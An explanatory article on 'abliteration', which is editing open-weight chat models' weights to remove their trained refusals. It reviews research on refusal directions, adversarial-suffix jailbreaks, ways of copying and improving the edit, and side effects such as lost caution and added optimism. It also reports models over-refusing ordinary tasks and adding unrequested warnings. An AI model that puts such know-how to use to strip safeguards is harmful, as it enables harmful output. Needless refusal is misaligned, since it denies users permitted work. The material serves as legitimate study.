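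The 13 chat models in the new experiments were four sizes of Qwen, three of Llama 2, and two each of Llama 3, Gemma and Yi. The smallest had 1.8 billion parameters. To test removing the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, covering ten categories including fraud, malware and harassment. They searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" to identify refusals, and used a judge model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to classify whether the reply was harmful.

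The second score guards against mistaking a broken model for a compliant one. Arditi gave the example of a model that answers everything with "turtle turtle turtle". That model would never refuse, but the judge model would rate all its replies as safe.

Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals across the models and led them to give harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues measured a drop in Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 95% to 1%.

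For the opposite test, Arditi and colleagues took harmless instructions and raised the component along r̂ to its average level on harmful requests. In the three-number example, this raises the harmless mean's component from 1.4 to 6.4, which turns (1, 1, 1) into (4, 5, 1), the harmful mean. The models began to refuse ordinary tasks. When asked why gamification matters in education, Gemma 7B answered that it was "not appropriate for educational purposes" and could be addictive. It also refused to list five books about machine learning, on the grounds that people can use machine learning maliciously. The added vector evidently did more than make a stock apology more likely, because the model gave a reason that fit each request.

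The result of this second test is particularly convincing in the April preview, because the team had chosen each direction only for its ability to stop refusals, without checking whether it could also cause them. In the final paper, a direction had to be able to cause refusals to be selected, so success on the second test is less surprising.

Jailbreaks of unedited models also provide some support. Some add a string of odd-looking text, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Arditi reported that the refusal direction is strong while the model reads the request, with or without the suffix, but by the start of the reply it is far weaker after an adversarial suffix than after random text of the same length. The jailbreak appears to work partly by suppressing the same direction that abliteration removes.

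These experiments are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal, but they don't establish what it represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for convenience and allow that it may represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could name. They also don't know how the model computes it from the text of a request. It may not be the only such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect.

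All 13 models came out in 2023 or early 2024. The researchers said they were not certain the finding would hold for later models, which might be larger and trained differently.

### What happened to the models' other abilities

To check whether the edit had damaged the models' other abilities, Arditi and colleagues ran the edited and original models on four standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, ARC has school science questions, and GSM8K has mathematical word problems. TruthfulQA has questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The table gives each model's percentage score after the edit, followed by its original score.

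| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.8 / 51.7 | 51.7 / 51.5 | 31.3 / 32.0 | 44.7 / 47.1 |
| Yi 34B | 73.5 / 74.9 | 65.6 / 64.9 | 65.5 / 65.0 | 51.9 / 55.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.1 / 63.0 | 65.2 / 65.4 | 54.5 / 53.0 | 51.8 / 52.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8 / 79.9 | 71.5 / 71.8 | 90.8 / 91.2 | 59.5 / 61.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 76.5 / 77.2 | 67.2 / 67.6 | 76.3 / 75.5 | 55.0 / 56.4 |

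The edit made little difference on the first three tests. Of the 15 scores, seven rose and eight fell, none by more than 1.5 points. Llama 3 70B's MMLU score fell by a tenth of a point.

All five models did worse on TruthfulQA, however, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The test has only 817 questions, so a two-point drop in one model could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when every model drops. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of the questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that chat models refuse to discuss. An unedited model may do better on these questions partly because it is more cautious about endorsing dubious claims, in which case the edit removed some useful caution along with the refusals.

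The results rule out a large general loss of knowledge or reasoning in these models, but they are less informative about fiction. In three of the tests the model chooses among given answers, and in GSM8K it gives a number. None of the tests requires it to keep a character consistent over a hundred turns of a story. Later studies have looked for damage that tests like these can miss.

### Limits that a system prompt can still set

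An edited model may still decline requests if its system prompt tells it to. Arditi and colleagues found this by testing edited versions of Llama 2 and Qwen on 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. They ran each model once with its developer's default system prompt and once without one, and a judge model counted the harmful answers.

| Edited model | Harmful answers with default system prompt | Harmful answers without it |
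|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt tells the model at some length to be safe and avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues infer that the edit removes the model's trained tendency to refuse but not its ability to follow instructions. An edited Llama 2 with the safety prompt therefore avoids harmful answers by following the prompt's instructions.

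The wording of Llama 2's safety prompt cannot alone account for the gap between the two families, because Qwen's scores barely changed when the researchers gave it the same prompt. The scores fit two other explanations. Llama 2 may give its system prompt more weight than Qwen does, or the familiar safety prompt may trigger refusals in Llama 2 by some route that the edit does not block.

This result matters for role-play because a character card is part of the system prompt. Suppose the innkeeper's card says that she never reveals where the grain is, and that the story skips over torture and sex. A model that has lost its trained refusals but still follows instructions can keep to both rules. The user, rather than the model's developer, would then set the story's limits.

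The contrast between Llama 2 and Qwen suggests that how well this works will vary between models. Even with an explicit safety prompt, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of the requests. HarmBench also tests one request at a time, whereas in a long story the card may be thousands of words behind the current scene, and the user may be trying to get the model to ignore it. Anyone who runs the model can also delete the instructions, so they only restrain people who want the limits.

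## How much refusal remains in Llama 3.1 and in newer models

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, less than three months after FailSpy's first abliterated Llama 3. Hobbyists soon abliterated the new models too. For two of the best-known versions, they copied the edit from Llama 3 instead of computing a refusal direction for Llama 3.1.

### Copying the edit from Llama 3

The developer grimjim made *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated_via_adapter* by taking the change that abliteration had made to Llama 3 8B and adding it to Llama 3.1 8B. grimjim isolated this change by subtracting the weights of Meta's original Llama 3 model from those of FailSpy's abliterated version, then stored it as a LoRA. Maxime Labonne, who wrote the abliteration tutorial, did the same with the 70-billion-parameter models and published the result as *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated* (short for "LoRA-abliterated").

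A change made for one model need not suit another. Suppose a matrix is W in Llama 3 and V in Llama 3.1. Weight orthogonalisation changes W by −r̂r̂ᵀW, and adding the same change to V gives

V′ = V − r̂r̂ᵀW.

The component of V′ along r̂ is r̂ᵀV − r̂ᵀW, so the copied edit cancels the refusal direction only to the extent that both models' weights have the same component along it. For example, if r̂ is again (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a column is (2, 6, 1) in Llama 3 and (3, 6, 1) in Llama 3.1, the components are 6 and 6.6. The copied edit subtracts (3.6, 4.8, 0) from the Llama 3.1 column and leaves (−0.6, 1.2, 1), which still has a component of 0.6. An edit computed for Llama 3.1 would leave zero. Either edit removes refusals only if Llama 3.1 still uses this direction for refusal.

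grimjim reported that the copied edit "appears to work" and inferred that the two releases have many internal features in common. It worked less well on a close relative. The page for *Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite-lorabilterated-8B* describes adding the same LoRA to a version of Llama 3.1 8B made by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Refusals fell only partly, mainly when a request came as a hypothetical or as role-play. The page offers the guess that distillation had passed on extra safety training, which the model encoded in some other way.

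The evidence on how well the copied edit works in Llama 3.1 is mostly anecdotal. Labonne called the 70B model "fully uncensored in my tests" but gave no refusal rate. One role-player, McUH, wrote in *Pretty good for RP* that it still hesitated in extreme cases. FailSpy, who had warned that the edited Llama 3 might still refuse, noted on the *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card* that the edit removed only "the strongest refusal direction".

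The evidence is better for edits computed on Llama 3.1 itself. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that removing a single direction was enough to suppress Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful requests. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites another test on the same model, in which an attacker who could pick the best of 96 single-layer edits succeeded 99% of the time. An edit can therefore leave Llama 3.1 8B with little outright refusal, at least on requests like those in the tests.

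### Caution that survives the edit

Arditi's group had left open whether the refusal direction represents harm or only the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying requests on which models make mistakes. Chat software wraps each message in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word. The researchers recorded activations at that last word and at the end of the template.

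When the model answered a harmful request, its representation of the request resembled those of other harmful requests at the user's last word, but resembled those of the harmless requests it answered by the end of the template. The model had apparently recognized the harm and then failed to refuse. In over-refusal, the model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the user's last word, a method that later work such as *HARC* (2026) has adopted. To test it, they gave models harmless requests, each followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the models had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers took the unchanged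 answer as a sign that the refusal direction had not changed the model's judgement.

The result for the refusal direction is less convincing than the one for harmfulness. A reader commenting on the team's online summary, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked what "refusal rate" meant in this test. The researchers replied that it was the share of "No" answers. They also said that the refusal direction seems to work by making refusal words more likely, and "No" is arguably one of those words. Adding the direction could therefore have produced the "No" whatever the model's judgement was. This objection does not apply to the harmfulness result, because a direction that only promoted refusal words would not produce "Certainly".

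Other results also suggest that models still represent harmfulness when they don't refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed this representation. They also used it to filter harmful requests. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, the filter was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built for this purpose.

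An abliterated model may therefore still represent a scene as dangerous and write about it cautiously. *Projected Abliteration* (2025), an article on Hugging Face, reports this for an edited Gemma 3 12B, which answered harmful test prompts but added disclaimers and safety advice. The remaining representation of danger would also explain the lectures FailSpy warned of.

Fictional framing has an effect of its own. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model to refuse jailbreaks and examined how its activations had shifted. (The model is Llama 3 in the abstract but Llama 3.1 in the description of the experiment.) The dominant direction of change responded mainly to harmful subjects. When the researchers removed it in a late layer, the model lost all of its new ability to refuse.

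Several smaller directions responded to the way a request was framed. Words such as "imagine" and "fictional" activated one that weakened the dominant direction, making refusal less likely. Mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, activated another that strengthened the dominant direction. Both effects were small, contributing −0.11 and 0.09 to the dominant direction, compared with 0.52 from the main direction in an earlier layer.

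Another direction was active when a prompt described an imaginary scenario and told the model to begin its reply by cheerfully agreeing to help. Removing this direction made the model stop refusing these jailbreaks, but it still refused the others. Pan and colleagues did their own training on jailbreaks, so Meta's training may have produced different small directions. Still, their results fit the half-abliterated SuperNova model, which became more compliant mainly in hypotheticals and role-play.

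### One direction, several, or a cone

If refusal depends on several directions, removing one should leave some refusal behind. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for several directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started from a random direction, rather than an average of activations, and adjusted it step by step until it met the requirements Arditi's group had set for its candidates: cause refusals when added, stop them when removed, and leave harmless replies unchanged.

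They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ, they required every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no negative λ,

to control refusal too. The mixtures form a cone, and the team found cones of several dimensions. They also showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing one in an early layer may change how much of the other the later layers write. Even under a stricter test, which required that removing one direction leave the other undisturbed, they found more than one refusal direction.

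*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reaches a similar view by analysing the activations. The original method averages the activations for all the harmful requests into one point. A self-organising map (SOM) fits several typical points to the same activations, and these yield several closely related directions. The paper reports that removing a selection of these directions suppresses refusal better than removing one.

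Wang and colleagues defended the single-direction account, but only for refusals that come from safety training. In both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using more than one direction did not improve control over these refusals. When the system prompt told the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not give reliable control.

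A narrower instruction, to refuse only harmful requests, did not protect Wang's models from losing their refusals when one direction was removed. In edited Llama 2 models, by contrast, the default safety prompt prevented most harmful answers. A character card that tells an edited Llama 3.1 to decline certain scenes may therefore be less dependable than the Llama 2 results suggested.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both sides in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and an older Qwen model. They report the comparison in detail for Gemma, in which the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Removing the safety direction largely ended safety refusals, but the models still declined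 roughly 30 to 50% of the requests they had refused for other reasons, such as missing information or an assumption that the model had a body.

The team then computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds. On a shared test, removing it reversed 69.5% of Llama 3's refusals, whereas directions from a single kind reversed between 14.1% and 39.1%. Removing one direction can apparently reverse most refusals if it is computed from varied enough requests, though nearly a third remained in this test.

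Much of the dispute comes from confusing the number of directions that can control refusal with the number that someone has to remove. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that many directions can control it. Wang and colleagues agree, having found that directions computed in three different ways work about equally well. They add that any one of these is enough for safety refusals. The existence of a cone of such directions therefore doesn't prove that a single-direction edit will leave refusals behind. Evidence for removing several directions has to come from comparing the edits themselves.

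### What later edits assume

Developers have revised the original edit, which removes the whole refusal direction. *Projected Abliteration* argues for removing only part of that direction, because the rest points away from the model's ordinary helpful behaviour rather than towards refusal, and removing it disturbs replies to harmless requests for no benefit. A related version also preserves the overall size of the weights it changes.

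A developer of an automated abliteration tool disputed this reasoning in the comments. The developer argued that models are trained only on harmless requests with helpful replies and harmful requests with refusals, so they have no reason to learn a difference between refusing and not complying. The developer had also tried the change and got slightly worse scores. The reply in the article's defence was that behaviour on harmless requests was already well tuned and best left alone.

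SOM edits still rely on refusal directions, but on several instead of one. Another group of edits takes the direction from a transformed version of the residual stream, meant to isolate what the model uses later on. Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) doesn't use a direction. It adjusts each chosen weight matrix until its outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones, while keeping the harmless outputs fixed. It requires no assumption about where or in what form a model stores refusal.

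ARA's developer justified it by claiming that the standard edit worked easily on older models but not on the latest ones. The commenter on *Projected Abliteration* had noticed the same in Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suspected that newer models store more in their weights, so any crude edit does more damage.

### Older and newer models compared

Richard Young's November 2026 paper *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested the claim. He used an older and a newer release from each of four families, with 22 to 32 billion parameters, plus a pair of smaller Qwen models. He applied three direction-based edits and ARA to every model, and a fourth direction-based edit to the small pair. A program tried 100 variants of each edit. It chose the variant with the fewest refusals among those that hardly changed how the model began its replies to harmless requests.

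He then tested the edited models on 972 harmful prompts that he had not used in this search, drawn from four public collections and a set of 200 requests for malicious code that he had compiled himself. A judge model, WildGuard, classified the replies. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model still refused. "Partial direction" is the version that preserves the helpful part of the direction and the size of the weights, and "several directions" is the SOM version.

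| Model and release year | Unedited | Single direction | Partial direction | Several directions | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (2026) | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
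| OLMo 3.1 32B (2025) | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 (2024) | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (2025) | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 72.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B (2026) | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 |

Refusal became harder to remove in some model pairs but not in others. Averaged over the direction-based edits, the newer model kept 37 percentage points more refusal than its predecessor in the OLMo pair, 17 more in the small pair, 11 more in the larger Qwen pair and 5 more in Gemma, but 1 fewer in Mistral. With ARA, the newer model kept 34 points more in the larger Qwen pair and 14 more in the small pair, but 26 fewer in Gemma, and the difference was small in OLMo and Mistral.

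No single edit worked best on every model. The best edit for each model left between 3.6% and 26.6% of refusals in the older models and between 0.6% and 18% in the newer ones. The choice of edit mattered more than the model's age, most of all for Gemma 4, where removing a single direction had no effect and ARA removed almost all refusals.

In the table, the partial and several-direction edits both beat the plain single-direction edit in all ten models, but the several-direction edit beat the partial one in only three. Improving the removal of one direction usually helped at least as much as removing more directions. This evidence is only suggestive, because Young's SOM edit differs from the published method in several ways and may understate how well that method works.

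### Why these figures are provisional

Young ran the search, which involves chance, only once for most of the edits. When he repeated it on the two small models, residual refusal changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and as much as 25.2. ARA's 14-point gap between the two models disappeared. Under both of his estimates of how much chance could matter in the larger models, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits clearly stood out among the differences between releases.

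Some newer models also refused more before anyone edited them. The unedited Mistral Small 3.2 refused 18 points more than its predecessor, and the newer Qwen models refused 13 and 16 points more. Relative to each model's refusal rate before editing, direction-based edits worked about as well on the new Qwen models as on the old ones, and better on the new Mistral.

The choice of prompts could reverse a result, so testing only one kind of request could lead to a wrong conclusion about the model as a whole. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on Young's malicious-code requests, but 7 points less on the public collections.

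Rescaling inside the Gemma and OLMo models also restores part of the removed refusal direction. Correcting the partial-direction edit for this lowered refusal in all four models by 3 to 20 points, though it badly damaged Gemma 4's other abilities. The gap between the two OLMo models stayed at 57 points, so rescaling does not explain it. Young mentions one possible explanation from work on a much smaller OLMo 2 model, though he did not test it in his own models. Training on refusals with more varied openings seems to spread refusal over more dimensions, which makes a single-direction edit less effective.

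His figures are also best read as upper limits on how much refusal remains, because he allowed each edit only a fixed number of attempts and very little change to the model. Hobbyists who accepted more change had already removed more of the refusals. One public edit of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the same prompts, while his best edit refused 14.0%. A public edit of OLMo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8% for his best. Both public edits had average scores on tests of other abilities within a point of the original models' scores.

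### What counts as a refusal

All these percentages depend on who or what decides that a reply is a refusal. The easiest method is searching for stock refusal phrases. It may count an abliterated model's full answer as a refusal if the answer ends with "I cannot recommend trying this", and it counts a reply that changes the subject without apology as compliance.

Young compared a list of 33 such phrases with WildGuard on the same replies. When he searched only the first 100 tokens, the two methods gave almost the same average refusal rate across the edited models, but their rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. When he searched the whole reply, the phrase count was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, largely because disclaimers tend to come late in long answers. The gap was about twice as wide for eight public abliterated models, which refused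 22.9% of the prompts according to the phrase count and 6.4% according to WildGuard.

Researchers measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the share of replies on which two raters agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters when most replies are alike. Two raters who each label 90% of replies as refusals at random will agree on 82% of them, yet their kappa is zero. Between the phrases and WildGuard, kappa was 0.73 for the unedited models and 0.40 for the edited versions of the larger ones. The edits had made the phrases a worse guide.

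Both methods match human judgement imperfectly. Young cites an earlier comparison in which agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for judge models fine-tuned for the task. Nobody has checked WildGuard against people on the output of edited models, and Young did not have any replies labelled by hand. A second judge model agreed closely with WildGuard, at 0.82, but both could make the same mistakes.

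A reply that isn't a refusal may still be of little use. When WildGuard did not count a larger edited model's reply as a refusal, a second classifier rated it harmful only about three quarters of the time. The rest presumably include evasions, vague generalities and wrong answers. About two thirds of the non-refusals also reached the test's length limit, so many were incomplete. In another study that Young cites, a single-direction edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

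For fiction, over-refusal may be the more relevant figure. Young also tried 350 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and refusals of these fell significantly in all but one of his 42 edited models. The exception was the single-direction edit of Gemma 4, which had failed anyway. But he sent each prompt on its own, with no character card or earlier story, to a model told only that it was a helpful assistant, so his percentages don't show how often a model would refuse during role-play. A refusal count would also miss a model that softens a scene without refusing, for example by having a soldier draw his knife on an innkeeper, then apologise and put it away.

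## What abliteration changes besides refusal, and how it affects fiction

The tests in the 2024 paper showed little damage apart from a small drop in truthfulness. Researchers have since edited more models with more methods, and some of the losses were much larger. They have also begun to study changes that exam questions detect poorly, such as changes in how cautious or agreeable a model is. These may matter more for fiction than a small drop in mathematics scores.

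### Mathematics

In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tried four abliteration tools on 16 chat models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He could compare ability before and after the edit in only three models, using three tools. One of those three searches through many variants of the edit, while the other two compute it in a single pass. The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that Arditi's group also used.

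| Model | Original | Searched edit | First one-pass edit | Second one-pass edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The changes range from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, both in the same model. Chance can shift one of these scores by two or three points, so the gain doesn't show improvement, and most of the small losses mean little. The searched edit clearly damaged Yi and probably damaged DeepSeek. Knowledge and common sense held up better, and no score fell by more than 1.6 points on MMLU or on a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

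Word problems are a sensitive test because one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Young also suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. But two of the three edits left Yi's mathematical ability intact, so any overlap does not make the loss inevitable. Those two edits may have removed less refusal, which his main results cannot rule out because they give refusal rates only for the searched edits. He ran each edit once and did not measure how editing affected Llama 3.1 8B's abilities.

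His later study, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, covers mostly larger models and found smaller losses. The 42 edited models' average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Some scores on individual tests fell further, and one edited version of OLMo 2 lost 13.2 points on a programming test.

In both studies, the search tried to limit damage by checking how far each edit changed the first token of the model's replies to harmless requests. The measure is the KL divergence,

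D = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i)),

where P(i) is the original model's probability of starting with token i and Q(i) is the edited model's. Suppose the original starts a story with "Once" 80% of the time and "The" 20% of the time, and the edited model does so 60% and 40% of the time. Then D = 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. This is just inside the limit of 0.1 that Young set in the later study.

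How much a model's first tokens changed was a poor predictor of how much ability it lost. Across 56 edited models in the later study, the correlation between the two was −0.03. In the earlier study, DeepSeek's first tokens changed less than any other model's, but it lost 4.5 points in mathematics. Mistral lost almost nothing, even though its first tokens changed seven times as much as DeepSeek's.

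Young got a better guide from complete replies. He took the original model's answers to harmless prompts and measured, token by token, how much less likely the edited model was to write the same thing. Models that differed more tended to lose more ability, with a correlation of −0.48. In several of the more effective edits, the difference was about 0.05 per token, so the edited model gave each token roughly 5% less probability. Over several hundred tokens, this adds up to a different text, though not necessarily a worse one. Because a story is a very long reply, checking only the first tokens does little to show how an edit will affect it.

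### Repairing an edited model

Maxime Labonne had already run into this problem in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. He edited Daredevil-8B, his own merge of Llama 3 models, and its scores fell on every benchmark he tried. The way he chose the refusal direction may partly explain the drop. He read the model's answers to four harmful requests and chose a direction that got all four answered, whereas Arditi's group had also required that the model's predictions on harmless requests stay nearly the same.

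Labonne then trained the edited model with DPO on a public collection of about 40,000 preference pairs. He chose DPO because he expected ordinary fine-tuning to damage the model further. The training recovered most of the lost performance, except on GSM8K, and he suspected that the collection had too few math problems. He reported that the model remained uncensored.

Labonne didn't give the unedited model the same training, so it's unclear whether DPO repaired the damage or just raised the scores as it would have for any similar model. He also didn't test the model's fiction.

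### Truthfulness and agreement

The drop in truthfulness has reappeared in newer models, and it has grown. In 2026 one enthusiast tested an edited Qwen3.5 27B with about 216,000 downloads. Its publisher, huihui-ai, describes the edit as crude. The model scored only 0.66 points below the original on MMLU, but on TruthfulQA it picked the best answer 5.75 points less often, and the share of probability it gave to true answers fell by 6.87 points.

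*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same for Llama 3.3 70B. The edit lowered the model's scores by 0.7 points on MMLU and 7.1 points on TruthfulQA. The largest TruthfulQA drop in the 2024 paper was 3.5 points.

The edited models may have become less cautious about dubious claims, as Arditi's group suspected, and they may also have become more agreeable. For example, TruthfulQA includes a question about whether juice fasts can detoxify the body. The wrong answers begin with "Yes", while the right one is that there is no scientific evidence that they can. A model more inclined to answer "yes" would do worse on questions like this even if it had lost no knowledge.

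Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found such a leaning in one of two edited models. He gave each model 22 pairs of opposed statements, most of them about the status of Taiwan, and asked whether each statement was true. A model's score was the probability of a yes answer for one side minus the probability for the other. If both probabilities rise by the same amount, say from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4, the score stays the same.

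This is roughly what happened to Bolt, a model from NVIDIA. The edit moved its scores by at most 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, mostly by making "yes" more likely on both sides. A Qwen model's scores moved by 0.21 to 0.34 towards Taiwan's position after its edit. It stopped refusing questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Ko's results show that a model can keep its opinions after losing its refusals, but they don't establish a general rule, because he used heavily compressed models and two different kinds of edit.

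### Optimism, doubt and mood

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tests whether abliteration affects a model's judgement when there is nothing to refuse. Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which language models play analysts, debaters and managers. He kept the analysts' reports and the debates fixed and varied only the model that played the research director, who predicted whether a share would rise or fall. He compared the official versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with huihui-ai's abliterated versions. Each of the four models made five predictions per share per week for 60 Warsaw shares across 18 weeks, which gave 21,600 predictions and no refusals.

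The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often, but neither was better at predicting prices. The original and edited models read identical reports, so the market's 15% rise during the period cannot explain the edited models' greater optimism. They were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

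Fafuła had the director add a one-sentence "confession" of the best point against its own decision. In the edited models' confessions, words of doubt such as "risk" and "uncertainty" fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words for Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 for Qwen. Words like "although" and "but" became more common, and the confessions grew by an average of 4 words for Gemma and 7 for Qwen. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.11 in Qwen. The edited models were as consistent as the originals when they were given the same decision five times.

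The result on optimism is the most reliable, because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. He finalized the list of doubt words only afterwards. All the edits came from one publisher, whose exact procedure is not public, and he tested the models on only one task, in Polish and in one role. Fafuła notes that the optimism could be part of a broader shift towards positivity or agreeableness.

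The lack of refusals to remove does not establish Fafuła's claim that the shift must be a pure side effect. Ablation also changes how a model processes harmless text, and if what it removes there supports everyday caution, the model would become less cautious even on tasks it never refuses. Alternatively, any edit of similar size might have disturbed the predictions. Fafuła did not try a similar edit along an unrelated direction, so his data cannot distinguish these explanations.

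*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a very different ability. The researchers planted a concept in a model's activations and tested whether the model would report that something was there. Removing some of the refusal direction widened the gap between correct reports and false alarms in all five models they tried, by as much as 58 points in Gemma 3 27B and 15 in OLMo 3.1 32B. Removing a random direction to the same extent mostly had no effect or narrowed the gap. At least one side effect therefore depends on the refusal direction itself. Perhaps models learn to deny having inner states much as they learn to decline requests, though the experiment does not establish this.

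Similar edits to a model's weights can deliberately change its mood and style. Labonne's tutorial mentions MopeyMule, a model that FailSpy made with the same technique to give it a melancholy way of talking. Because that change was intentional, it doesn't show that removing refusals alters a character's voice by accident.

### Which of the four complaints the edit can cure

No published experiment appears to have compared a model's fiction before and after abliteration. The closest substitute is work by Wuhrmann and colleagues for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use language models on the court's own computers to translate and summarise rulings. Some rulings describe violent and sexual crimes in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them, add warnings or leave things out. Role-players complain of similar behaviour, although a model writing fiction has to invent events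 rather than take them from a document.

Abliteration is best at fixing outright refusals. In one test, researchers built 5,200 requests in four languages from 100 of the most disturbing passages in published court rulings. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.8% of these requests before abliteration and none afterwards. However, the researchers had tuned the edit on 50 other court requests that the model refused, so a general-purpose edit may do less well on a violent story.

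Refusals are also partly random. When the researchers sent every request three times to five unedited models, 6.0% of requests got a refusal or a warning every time, and another 12.9% got one only once or twice. A role-player who retries a refused turn on an unedited model may well get the scene, but the refusal has already interrupted the story.

The edit reduces preaching much less than it reduces refusals. Llama added a warning or comment about the sensitive content to 7.9% of its replies before the edit and 5.1% afterwards. Some of the remaining warnings may be in replies to requests it used to refuse. But an unedited Gemma 4 refused almost none of the requests, so the edit would have few refusals to remove, and the model still attached a warning to 26.5% of its translations.

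In a system prompt, Wuhrmann's group told the unedited Llama that disturbing material was a normal part of the court's work and asked it not to give warnings. This mainly suppressed the warnings and reduced refusals only moderately, but a single sentence identifying the model as an assistant at the court halved the refusals. The group ran these prompts on only 500 requests, once each, so the comparison is tentative.

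There is weaker but encouraging evidence that abliteration makes a model's writing less timid. A judge model flagged 12.3% of the original Llama's summaries for leaving out or toning down explicit details, compared with 3.7% of the edited model's. Judge models agreed poorly on what counts as toning down, and the two models' summaries differed in length, which affects how much they leave out. But when the researchers read some of the summaries, they found that the original model had sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence that the edited model kept.

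This could help a user whose battle scenes come out vague. It is less likely to fix the lack of cunning that Yi and colleagues found in villains, because removing refusals does not teach a model to devise schemes. If the optimism in Fafuła's experiment carries over to stories, an edited model might even write more stories that turn out well, but nobody has tested this.

Abliteration makes no difference to the problem of models that change without warning, since any downloaded model stays as it is.

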